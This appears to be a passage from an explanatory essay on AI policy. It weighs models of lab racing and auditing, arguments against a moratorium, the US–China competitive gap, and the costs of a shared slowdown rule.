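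This probably exaggerates how much labs would speed up. Serving customers earns nothing in Gan's model, so labs would leave no computing power for them, which no real lab could afford. He also assumes that audits can only increase safety spending or make it more productive. But an auditor who found a serious flaw might slow a company down by delaying an AI model until the company had fixed the flaw. Whether that happens depends on how willing companies are to listen to auditors they have chosen themselves.

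### The case against slowing down

Trump objects to slowing down because he thinks second place is worth nothing. "You're going to have a winner and a loser," he said at the Accord's signing, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute's argument that an American moratorium would also "delay innovation" and "empower bureaucracies". Zuckerberg's remarks about Meta's own delay suggested that he sees no need for the whole industry to slow down.

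The fear of losing to China is a strong argument against slowing down alone. The United States is about seven months ahead, so if its labs stopped for a year while Chinese labs kept their pace, China would take the lead. Before that, the two countries would be almost level, which is when racing is most tempting in Roussel and colleagues' model. Chinese labs might slow down too, because they learn partly from American research, but nobody knows by how much.

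A rule that also bound China would avoid this problem unless China could cheat undetected. The dispute is then largely about whether China would sign such a rule and whether others could verify its compliance.

Slowing down would also do some harm, even if China fully complied. In Gan's main example, the common rule delays the most advanced AI by 51 months, and some people would die waiting for medicines it might have discovered. A less dangerous technology would justify a looser rule. When the risk from racing is 25% instead of 75%, the best common rule for the labs allows 12 times as much spending on capability research. Someone who thinks the danger is close to zero has little reason to accept any delay, even if every rival obeys the same rule.
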